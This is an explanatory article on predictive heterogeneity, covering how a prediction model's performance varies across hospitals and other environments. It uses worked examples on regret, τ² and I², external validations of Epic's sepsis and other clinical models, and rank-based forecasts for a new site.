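# Predictive heterogeneity: measuring how a model's performance varies across environments

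## What varies when a model moves between environments

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as death in hospital, from inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Researchers usually fit the model to one dataset and summarize its quality in a single score. Predictive heterogeneity is variation in how well inputs predict outcomes across hospitals, regions, years or groups of people. The term covers two quantities, either of which can be large while the other is zero. The first is how much the performance of a single fixed model differs between settings. The second is how much accuracy would improve if researchers fitted a separate model to each setting or group.

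*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the risk of death for hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its c-statistic, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.77 over all the cohorts (guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking 1). But the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87, so in a new hospital the model might separate patients well or only somewhat better than chance.

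### Environments, risk and shift

An environment is a setting whose data come from one joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. It can be a hospital, a country, a year or, in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025), an experimental condition. A sub-population is a part of one data set in which inputs and outcomes may be related differently than in the rest. It may be defined by a recorded attribute, such as sex, or by something nobody recorded.

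Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for the model. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[loss(f(X), Y)]

The loss is the penalty for one prediction. With squared error, the loss is (Y − f(X))², and the risk in an environment is the mean squared error there.

Two environments can differ in how common each input is while the distribution of outcomes given inputs stays the same, which is called covariate shift. If that distribution also differs, there is conditional shift too. Real changes usually mix the two, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) points out. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment from census data is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was fitted, and for 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people that the model already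 predicted poorly in West Virginia, or people with the same demographics may have a different chance of being employed in the two states. Reweighting the West Virginia data may fix the first problem, but the second may require new data from Maryland or additional inputs.

Conditional shift often comes from something the inputs leave out, such as a change in measurement errors, a change in people's behaviour, or an unrecorded factor becoming more common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tabular data, where missing variables make conditional shift prevalent, with images, where people label the same picture consistently and covariate shift is the more common problem.

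Covariate shift alone can change a model's risk. The risk is the expected loss at each input, averaged over the inputs that occur in an environment, so it changes with the mix of inputs, which medical statisticians call the case mix. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, a different case mix can produce genuine differences in performance even when every predictor has the same effect on the outcome in every population. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and that adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68. About a third of the fall seems to have occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

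### What an average hides

The standard way to fit a model to data from several environments is to minimise the average loss over all observations. Each environment then counts in proportion to its number of observations, so a model can predict very badly for a small hospital with hardly any effect on the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) identifies a common concern in robustness research that good average performance can hide fragile behaviour on minority groups or after a distribution shift.

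In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to pooled data from two Dutch teaching hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG, to predict readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care. When they applied it at Amsterdam University Medical Center, the mean predicted risk was 8.1% and the true rate was 5.9%. Nearly all of the error came from cardiac surgery patients, whose risk the model overestimated threefold, predicting 6.8% against a true rate of 2.2%. For the other patients, it predicted 9.3% and the true rate was 9.2%.

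The same difficulty arises with out-of-distribution risk, the risk in environments not used for training, because a single number has to summarise many risks. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats the environment as drawn at random, which makes the risk R_e(f) a random variable. The usual summaries of its distribution are the average, the worst case and a quantile. The α-quantile is the smallest value t such that the risk is at most t with probability at least α.

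Suppose a model has risk 0.1 in nine hospitals and 1.0 in a tenth, all equally likely. The average is 0.19, a risk that no hospital has. The worst case is 1.0. The 0.9-quantile is 0.1 and the 0.95-quantile is 1.0, so a small change in the quantile level α can determine whether the tenth hospital affects the result. Eastwood and colleagues favour the quantile because they think the average offers too little protection and the worst case leads to overly cautious models built for unlikely outcomes. Using the quantile means assuming that future environments come from the same source as past ones, and estimating a high quantile precisely requires many environments. Nobody can minimise the worst case over all conceivable environments without restricting how those environments may differ.

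### One model's risk and the gain from several

All three summaries describe the risk of one fixed model. They do not measure whether a separate model for each environment would do better, and two small constructed cases show that the answer can be the opposite of what the summaries suggest.

In this example, two environments have equal weight. In both, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has mean 0 and is independent of X. The predictive family, the set of allowed models, consists of straight lines a + bX. The pooled model is the line with the lowest average squared error over both environments combined.

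In case A, Y = X + noise in the first environment and Y = −X + noise in the second, with noise variance 0.25 in both. The best intercept is 0. A line with slope b has error (1 − b)² + 0.25 in the first environment and (1 + b)² + 0.25 in the second. These average 1 + b² + 0.25, which is lowest at b = 0, so the pooled model always predicts 0 and has error 1.25 in each environment. Its performance spread, the difference in one fixed model's risk between environments, is therefore zero. But fitting a separate line in each environment, with slopes 1 and −1, reduces the error to 0.25 in both.

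In case B, Y = X + noise in both environments, but the noise variance is 0.1 in the first and 1.9 in the second. The pooled model has slope 1, so its mean squared error in each environment equals the noise variance. A separate model for each environment would also have slope 1, so it would not reduce the error.

An auditor who compared each pooled model's scores between environments would pass the first model and flag the second, even though a new model would help in case A and not in case B. The type of shift doesn't distinguish the cases either. Both are pure conditional shift, since X has the same distribution in every environment. The direction of the relationship changes in case A, while only the amount of noise around it changes in case B.

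### Regret

A quantity that tells the cases apart is regret: a model's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that any model in the predictive family could reach there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, brought it into the study of shifting distributions. In symbols, with g ranging over the family:

Regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − min_g R_e(g)

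In case A the pooled model's regret is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 in both environments. In case B it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 in the first and 1.9 − 1.9 = 0 in the second.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model's risk in the two environments | 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.1 and 1.9 |
| Performance spread | 0 | 1.8 |
| Risk of separate models | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.1 and 1.9 |
| Pooled model's regret | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
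| Average gain from separate models | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the average of the row above it. In general, the average gain from separate models equals the pooled model's average regret. The level of regret matters here, not its spread, because in case A the regret is spread as evenly as the risk.

Freni and colleagues show why noise drops out of the regret. Suppose the predictive family contains each environment's true regression function, which gives the mean outcome for every input. Then under squared error the noise variance appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels, so the regret equals the mean squared distance between the model and that function. In case A this is the mean of (X − 0)², which is 1. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the same subtraction as removing each distribution's intrinsic difficulty.

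*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines "transfer deterioration" as a model's error in a new setting divided by the error it would have had if re-estimated on that setting's own data. This measure is closely related to regret, but it is a ratio rather than a difference. With unlimited data, it would be 1.25/0.25 = 5 in case A and 1 in case B.

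Minimising the largest risk and minimising the largest regret can also select different models. Agarwal and Zhang give an example of estimating a mean under squared error, with only two estimates available, 0.3 and 0.6. Under one distribution the observation is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the true mean is 0.5 and noise alone adds 0.25 to any estimate's risk. The estimate 0.3 has risks 0.04 and 0.29, and the estimate 0.6 has risks 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the largest risk selects 0.6, because both estimates have their largest risk under the noisy distribution, where 0.6 is slightly better. But 0.6 is far from the first mean, so its largest regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3, and minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

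Minimising the largest regret can also select the model that looks worse, as a second example in the same paper shows. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments. A rival looks clearly preferable, with a risk of just over 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. But a third model in the family has zero risk in the first environment and a risk of 1 in the second. This raises the other two models' regret in the first environment, so minimising the largest regret selects the model with risks of 0.5 and 0.9. Regret therefore depends on which other models the family contains. It can also be zero when predictions are poor, as it is for the people in the second environment of case B. Computing it requires enough labelled data from an environment to know how well the best model could do there.

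### What the gain depends on

The errors in case A are equal because the two environments have equal weight. If three quarters of the data come from the first environment, the pooled slope moves to 0.5 and the errors become 0.5 and 2.5, a spread of 2, although neither environment changed. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) also reports simulations in which the pooled estimate's worst regret rose substantially as the group proportions shifted. The pooled estimate was more sensitive to the shift than the three alternatives tested.

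The gain from fitting separate models also depends on the predictive family. In case A, no curve would improve the pooled model, because the two environments' mean outcomes cancel at every value of X. If X instead comes from the positive half of a normal distribution in the first environment and the negative half in the second, the outcome is |X| plus noise in both. A single V-shaped function then reaches an error of 0.25 in each environment, and separate models do no better. If only straight lines are available, however, the best pooled line is flat and has an error of about 0.61, while separate lines still reach 0.25. This gain arises under pure covariate shift because the family is too simple for the data.

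In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind for classifiers. They define the "benefit-of-splitting" as the worse-off group's loss under the best single classifier minus the worse-off group's loss under separate classifiers. With no restriction on the classifiers, the benefit is greatest when two groups have similar inputs but different relationships between input and label, as in case A. When the inputs hardly overlap, one flexible classifier can serve both groups.

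Splitting never hurts on these measures when data are unlimited, but it can when data are scarce, because each separate model learns from fewer observations. In case B, with 20 observations from each environment, estimation error adds roughly 0.10 to the average risk of the separate lines and 0.05 to that of the pooled line. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) treat full pooling and fully separate models as two extremes, neither adequate in general. They write that most practical methods share some information between groups and let the rest differ.

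The Dutch hospitals come close to case B. Dam and colleagues measured ranking accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the c-statistic expressed as a percentage. The pooled model scored 70.9 at Maasstad and 74.0 at OLVG, a modest difference of about two standard deviations of either score across repeated splits of the data. Each hospital's own model scored the same as the pooled model, so local models did not improve performance at either hospital. At the Amsterdam centre, which had contributed no data to the pooled model, the local model scored higher, with 76.5 against 71.1. Among patients without cardiac surgery, its lead shrank to 1.5 points (68.1 against 66.6).

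### One word for three quantities

Researchers use "heterogeneity" for all of this. Van Calster and colleagues mean differences in a model's performance between locations and over time, which is performance spread. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, mean the most that a predictive family can gain from dividing the data into sub-populations, measured in units of information instead of squared error. Case B is heterogeneous only in the first sense, and case A only in the second. Liu and colleagues say that data heterogeneity has no uniform formulation and means different things in ecology, economics and machine learning.

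A third usage concerns the features rather than the predictions. Dam and colleagues used a network trained to reconstruct patient records to compare their hospitals' patients. The idea is that a record the network reconstructs badly is unlike those it was trained on. Related work examines how a model's internal features vary between environments among cases with the same label. Variation in the inputs need not accompany variation in either of the other quantities. In both constructed cases, X has the same distribution in the two environments, so a detector that uses only X would find no difference. Bi and colleagues recommend that any analysis of heterogeneity state which unit differs (a person, site or period) and which component of the data or the model varies between those units.

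## Measuring the spread of one model's performance

To measure performance spread, researchers test one fixed model in several environments and compare its scores. Suppose two models each classify 400 patients at each of five hospitals, with these error rates, in percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Hospital 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Hospital 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Hospital 4 | 11 | 13 |
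| Hospital 5 | 22 | 14 |
| Mean | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 0.84 |
| Range | 14 | 2 |
| Worst-environment gap | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8-quantile | 11 | 13 |
| 0.9-quantile | 22 | 14 |

Model A makes fewer errors on average, but it misclassifies more than a fifth of the patients at hospital 5. Model B makes slightly more errors on average, but its error rate is almost the same at every hospital. The choice between them depends on how much the worst hospital should count, which is a separate question from how to measure the spread.

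### Range, standard deviation, gap and quantile

Write R_e for the model's risk in environment e, R̄ for the mean risk and k for the number of environments. Then:

Range = largest R_e − smallest R_e

Standard deviation = √[Σ(R_e − R̄)² / (k − 1)]

Worst-environment gap = largest R_e − R̄

For model A, the squared distances from the mean are 16, 9, 4, 1 and 100. They add up to 130. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 32.5, whose square root is 5.7 points.

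The range depends only on the best and worst environments. It also tends to grow as researchers test in more environments. If true risks follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations across five hospitals and 4.5 across fifty, so a model can look less stable just because it was tested at more sites.

The standard deviation uses every environment but treats error rates above and below the mean alike. A model with error rates of 16, 15, 14, 13 and 2% has the same mean, range and standard deviation as model A, but its outlier is a hospital where it does unusually well. The worst-environment gap is 4 points for this model and 10 for model A, but it doesn't reflect how the remaining hospitals differ from one another.

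A quantile doesn't measure how bad performance gets beyond it. The 0.8-quantile is 11 for model A and 13 for model B, so A looks better. At the 0.9-quantile, B looks better because hospital 5 now affects the result.

The range, the standard deviation and the gap also do not reflect the level of risk, so all three are zero for a model that misclassifies half the patients at every hospital. Unless the analyst adds weights, all of these summaries count a hospital with 50 patients as much as one with 5,000.

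### True variation and sampling noise

Some of the observed spread is due to chance. If a model's true error rate is p, the rate observed among n patients has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. With p = 0.128 and n = 400, this is 1.7 percentage points. Five hospitals with the same true error rate would therefore show a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Model B's standard deviation is 0.84 points, so its results show no sign of true variation. Model A's is 5.7 points, more than three times what chance alone would produce.

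Noise inflates the worst-environment gap too. If model B's true error rate were 12.8% at every hospital, the worst observed rate would still average about 1.9 points above the mean, which is more than the model's actual gap of 1.2 points.

Random-effects meta-analysis, a method for combining results from separate studies, makes the separation formal. It treats the result in environment e as a sum of an overall mean, a true deviation for that environment and sampling error. The true deviations have variance τ² (tau-squared), and the sampling error has variance s_e². The calculation starts from Cochran's Q, which adds up squared distances from the weighted mean ȳ and gives precise results more weight:

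Q = Σ w_e (y_e − ȳ)², with w_e = 1/s_e²

If the true risk were the same everywhere, Q would average k − 1. With five hospitals that is 4, and Q would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. Any excess over k − 1 suggests true variation, and a common formula converts it into an estimate of τ²:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw_e − Σw_e²/Σw_e], or 0 if this is negative

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q, or 0 if this is negative

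I² (I-squared) estimates what share of the observed variation is true variation.

For model A, the mean error rate gives a single sampling variance for all five hospitals of 12 × 88 / 400 = 2.64 squared points, so Q = 130/2.64 = 49.2. With equal weights, τ² is the observed variance minus the sampling variance, 32.5 − 2.64 = 29.9, so τ is about 5.5 points. I² is 92%. For model B, Q is 1.0, below the 4 expected from chance alone, so the estimates of τ and I² are both 0.

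Five hospitals are too few to estimate τ precisely. Under the usual assumption that true deviations follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 3 to 16 points for model A and from 0 to 1.7 for model B. The estimate also depends on how the hospitals are weighted. Using a separate sampling variance for each hospital lowers the estimate for model A to 4.3 points, because hospital 5 has the highest error rate, which makes its result the noisiest and gives it the least weight.

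τ also doesn't measure the shape of the variation. Model A's standard deviation across hospitals 1 to 4 is 1.3 points, which is less than the noise. All of its detectable spread comes from one hospital, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.5 points describes this pattern badly. Prediction intervals for a new hospital usually assume such a curve.

### Why I² does not measure the size of the spread

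When every environment has the same sampling variance s², I² is roughly τ²/(τ² + s²). Testing more patients reduces s², which moves I² towards 100% even if the model and the hospitals stay the same. With a τ of 5.5 points and an error rate near 12%, I² would be about 53% with 40 patients per hospital, 92% with 400 and 99.9% with 40,000.

A small spread can therefore produce a high I². If a model's true error rate varied by only half a point around 12.8%, with 100,000 patients at each hospital, its I² would be about 96%. That is higher than model A's 92%, even though this model's τ is one-eleventh as large. τ is in the same units as the error rate, so a reader can judge whether the spread matters, whereas I² gives only the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain.

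### Epic's clinical tools

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, trains predictive models on data from a few hospitals and offers the models to its customers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 published studies in which outside researchers tested these models, spanning 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The review pools the models' AUROC, also called the c-statistic.

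| Tool predicts | Results pooled | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest | I² | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 97.2% | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 99.7% | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 93.6% | 0.73 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 96.9% | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 98.6% | 0.77 |

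The readmission model has the widest range, 0.25, but the lowest I², while the missed-appointment model has the narrowest range, 0.07, but an I² of 98.6%. The studies' precision explains much of this mismatch. One of the two missed-appointment studies had 92,457 patients, while the lowest readmission result came from 467 patients who were receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Without that result, the readmission results range only from 0.69 to 0.76.

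Patel and colleagues infer from the high I² values that a pooled mean will not describe how a model performs at different sites. I² alone cannot support this conclusion, but the eleven individual results for sepsis do. Their standard deviation is 0.063, and each came from at least 33,000 patients, so sampling error is small and τ must also be about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled value, 0.61 to 0.70, describes uncertainty about the average, and five of the eleven results fall outside it. None of the eleven reaches 0.76, the lower end of Epic's own interval.

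Nine of the eleven results come from one study of a hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan, so they do not represent eleven independent hospitals. Michigan also supplied four of the fifteen deterioration results. In the network study, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The range also depends on which studies a reviewer includes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the same model in external tests.

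Several of Epic's tools, including the sepsis model, now have a second version, which Patel and colleagues expect hospitals to be able to adapt to their own data. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the old version of the sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

Those counts appear in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The new model did better than the old one at all four, but each system had first fine-tuned it on its own past patients, so these scores do not measure the spread of one fixed model. Wong and colleagues say they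 cannot comment on how the model would perform without fine-tuning.

Performance varied less for another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites in a community health system. But the spread depends on the environments as well as the model, and these four sites may have been more alike than the hospitals that tested Epic's model.

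### Environments that differ in difficulty

Even when noise is negligible, a raw error rate depends on both the model's quality and the environment's difficulty. A useless rule that predicts survival for every patient is wrong for 8% of patients at a hospital where 8% die and for 22% at a hospital where 22% die. Its spread is as wide as model A's, even though the rule works the same way at both hospitals.

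One correction divides the risk by the lowest risk that the predictive family could reach in that environment:

Relative risk_e(f) = R_e(f) / min_g R_e(g)

Andrews and colleagues use a ratio of this kind, called transfer deterioration, for economic models. Suppose the best achievable error rates at the five hospitals are 7.3, 8.2, 9.1, 10 and 20%. Model A's ratio is then 1.1 at every hospital, so its error rates vary only because prediction is harder at some hospitals than at others. If 8% were achievable everywhere instead, the ratios would be 1.0, 1.1, 1.25, 1.4 and 2.75, and hospital 5 would have the most room for a better model.

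The ratio corrects the comparison between environments, but equal ratios do not show that a model is good. In the constructed example with slopes of 1 and −1, the pooled line's ratio was 5 in both environments, meaning its error was five times the lowest achievable. The ratio can also exaggerate small gaps when the achievable error is low. An error rate of 0.2% where 0.1% is achievable and an error rate of 40% where 20% is achievable both give a ratio of 2, but the second model makes 200 times as many avoidable errors. The ratio also leaves out the total error rate, which is 22% for patients at hospital 5 whether or not a lower rate was achievable.

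The best achievable error is also unknown in practice. An analyst can fit a new model at each hospital and use its error on fresh patients as the denominator. But a model fitted to a few hundred patients will usually have a higher error than the best one in the family, so the denominator is too large and the ratio too small, possibly below 1.

A benchmark that takes less work to obtain is a second model tested on the same patients. Wong and colleagues ran the old sepsis model silently alongside the new one. Across the four systems, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. Because both models were tested on the same encounters, easier patients cannot explain the new model's lead at each site. It is less clear whether the lead comes from the new model's algorithm, which uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, from its local fine-tuning,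 or from both.

Difficulty also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* scored one model against three definitions of sepsis and found AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. This 0.09 difference arose without any change of hospital, yet it is almost as large as the 0.10 difference between the four health systems. If hospitals label sepsis differently, the labels may account for part of the apparent spread in performance between them.

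The unit of analysis also affects the results. Wong and colleagues counted each hospital encounter once in the figures above. When they evaluated every prediction made during a stay, the AUROCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83, and Emory dropped from second place to third.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event. Either AUROC or calibration can worsen in a new environment while the other holds steady.

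Suppose a model predicts risks of 5, 10 and 20% for three equally large groups of patients. Those are the true rates at one hospital, and at another the true rates are 2.5, 5 and 10%. The model ranks the groups correctly at both hospitals, but its predictions at the second are twice the true rates. A real example is the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a British score for the risk of death after surgery. Libnanews' *Risk after surgery* reports that a New Zealand team tested it on 360,140 patients and found an AUROC of 0.906 but poor calibration.

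Conversely, a model can be perfectly calibrated at a hospital and have an AUROC of 0.5. This happens if every patient there has a true risk of 10% and the model predicts 10% for all of them.

For a hospital that issues alerts, the scale of the scores matters as much as their order. Epic's new sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14, Oregon at 29, MetroHealth at 35 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than one would expect from its AUROC of 0.82. The thresholds may differ because patients who develop sepsis look less ill beforehand at some hospitals than at others, so the differences do not prove poor calibration. But they do show that hospitals with similar AUROCs can have a large practical difference that AUROC does not measure.

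Patel and colleagues report that, at the same threshold score of 45, the end-of-life index identified 63% of deaths among Stanford patients with metastatic cancer and 23% among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States. Its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged, was 70% in the first population and 98% in the second. The AUROC, which measures how well the index ranks patients by risk, was 0.73 in the first and 0.82 in the second, so the index missed a much larger share of deaths in the population it ranked better. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis reported no calibration figures, so Patel and colleagues could pool only ranking performance.

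### When nobody reports the groups

The same statistics apply to sub-populations within one data set, such as men and women, provided that researchers report a score for each group. Radiology researchers seldom do. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products. Of those studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age band or race and ethnicity, and 83 gave the product's performance by group. Only 77 studies gave both, and only 8 did so for race and ethnicity.

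Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by group. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer sponsorship made no detectable difference either. Official documents also lacked these figures, at least in Japan, where *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity, and no package insert with figures by site.

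Without group scores, a reader can still work out how bad the worst case might be. Walston and colleagues use a formula for the lowest sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) that a group could have, given the overall sensitivity S and the group's share x:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

The formula assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. One chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies, in which women made up 47% of patients. If all the missed cases were women, the product would miss 0.16/0.47 = 34% of the women with disease, so its sensitivity for women would be 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the lower limit is zero. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, but Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients. The formula gives only a lower limit, which is not evidence that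 the product performs worse for women.

Reporting scores by group helps only if the groups are large enough, and for sensitivity that means enough patients with the disease. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes at least 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex. If a tenth of the people tested have the disease, this requires testing about 2,800 people. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis data sets they examined may be too small to compare men and women.

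Even a very large study can have too few cases to compare facilities. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's sepsis model for children that covered 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. Only 189 of those visits involved sepsis. The model identified 36% of the cases overall and 22% of those among Black children. With 189 cases, the overall figure has a standard error of 3.5 points. A typical facility would have about 24 cases and a standard error near 10 points, so only the largest differences between facilities would be detectable. The figure for Black children is uncertain for the same reason. If 50 of the 189 cases were theirs, its 95% interval would run from roughly 10% to 34%.

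## Forecasting performance in the next environment

In the five-hospital example, researchers have already tested the model at every hospital. Managers at a sixth hospital need a forecast of how it will perform there, and they can use the first five results only if they assume something about how the hospitals are related. The usual assumption is that the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the same six error rates is equally likely. This holds for hospitals drawn at random from one large population, but often fails for successive years at one hospital because patients and treatments change over time.

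### The rank argument

Suppose researchers fix a model and then measure its error rate at n hospitals that played no part in building it. With the next hospital there are n + 1. One of them has the highest error rate, and because their order carries no information, each is equally likely to be that one. The next hospital is therefore the worst with probability 1/(n + 1), or a little less if hospitals can tie:

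P(next error > highest of the n errors) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance that the next error rate exceeds the k-th lowest of the n observed so far is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Model A's error rates at five hospitals were 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22%, so the chance of an error rate above 22% at the next hospital is at most 1/6, and the chance of one above 11% is at most 2/6.

This argument requires no assumptions about the model, the type of shift or the shape of the distribution of error rates. But it puts no upper limit on the next hospital's error rate. If the rate is above 22%, it could be 23% or 90%. Reaching the usual levels of confidence also takes many environments. The chance that the next hospital is the worst falls to 5% only after 19 hospitals have been tested. With n tested hospitals, the interval from the lowest to the highest observed error rate contains the next one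 with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 67% for five hospitals and reaches 95% at 39.

The figure of 1 in 6 is an average over all the sets of six hospitals that researchers might have drawn. If the first five happened to be easy, the true chance for the sixth is higher, and researchers may not be able to tell this from the five results. Someone who knows that the sixth hospital is a specialist cancer centre should not use the figure at all, because that knowledge breaks the assumption behind it.

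The limit also applies to error rates measured on samples of similar size. If the sixth hospital tests the model on 40 patients instead of 400, its measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and chance alone could easily make it the highest or lowest of the six.

### Environments that helped to build the model

A model's performance at a hospital whose data was used to fit it is not exchangeable with its performance at a new hospital, because fitting adjusted the model to the first hospital only. In the extreme case, a model that memorises every patient from five training hospitals makes no errors there. Almost any result at a sixth hospital is worse, so the chance that the sixth has the worst result is close to 1, instead of the 1/6 expected under exchangeability.

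Tuning causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a team trains 20 models on other data, tests them all at the five hospitals and keeps the one whose highest error rate is lowest. If the error rates are independent draws from one distribution, no model is better than another, and the team has picked the one with the luckiest five results. The chance that this model does worse at the sixth hospital than at any of the first five is about 1 in 2. Real models tend to have high error rates at the same hospitals, so the effect is usually smaller, but the limit of 1 in 6 no longer holds.

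A team with only five hospitals could leave out each one in turn, train on the other four and test on the one left out. This gives five results, but each is for a different model, and none is for the final model trained on all five hospitals. Andrews and colleagues, in their work on economic models, acknowledge that training on every available data set leaves no "fresh" ones for evaluation, and that a guarantee would then require restrictions on the training method that would exclude flexible machine learning.

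### A prediction interval for model A

Random-effects meta-analysis, which supplied the estimate of τ² (the variance of the true error rates between hospitals), also gives a forecast. It assumes that the true error rates follow a normal distribution. A common form of the 95% prediction interval is:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the 97.5th percentile of a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, for k environments. τ² represents how far a new hospital's performance may lie from the mean, and SE² represents uncertainty about the mean.

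For model A, the mean is 12.0%, τ² is 29.9 and SE² is 32.5/5 = 6.5. The square root of τ² + SE² = 36.4 is 6.03, and t with three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the interval is 12.0 ± 19.2, or −7.2% to 31.2%. Values below zero are impossible, but the interval includes them because the formula puts a symmetric curve around the mean and model A's spread is large relative to its mean. Cutting the interval off at zero would hide these values without correcting the curve.

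The usual remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, which replaces an error rate p with ln[p/(1 − p)]. Logits can take any value, and converting them back always gives a rate between 0 and 100%. Model A's five logits have a mean of −2.06 and a variance of 0.215, of which sampling noise accounts for about 0.026. The same formula gives an interval from −3.59 to −0.53, which converts back to 2.7% to 37%. Analysts often treat the c-statistic this way too, because it cannot exceed 1. For the COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the interval of 0.63 to 0.87 extends further below 0.77 than above it, as expected.

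Switching to the logit scale does not make a bell curve fit model A's results any better, because hospitals 1 to 4 still differ by no more than noise would produce and hospital 5 still lies far from the rest.

It also doesn't help with the shortage of environments. The multiplier t is 12.7 with three hospitals, 3.18 with five and 2.10 with twenty. The formula also treats τ as known, although with only five hospitals τ could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 points. If τ were 3, the interval on the original scale would be 5% to 19%. If it were 16, the upper end would be 46%. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from having so few hospitals.

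With only five hospitals, the rank argument cannot give a 95% interval of any width. The random-effects formula can, but only by assuming the shape of the distribution. Andrews and colleagues similarly contrast their own intervals with earlier intervals for the effects of microcredit, which are valid only if a parametric model of how effects vary between settings is correct.

### Forecasts for economic models

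*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* extends the rank argument to models that must be trained first. Andrews and colleagues asked whether economic theories predict better in new settings than general-purpose machine learning does. Their data come from 44 subject pools in 14 papers. Each subject stated a certainty equivalent for a lottery, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery. The models predict this amount from the lottery's two prizes and their probabilities.

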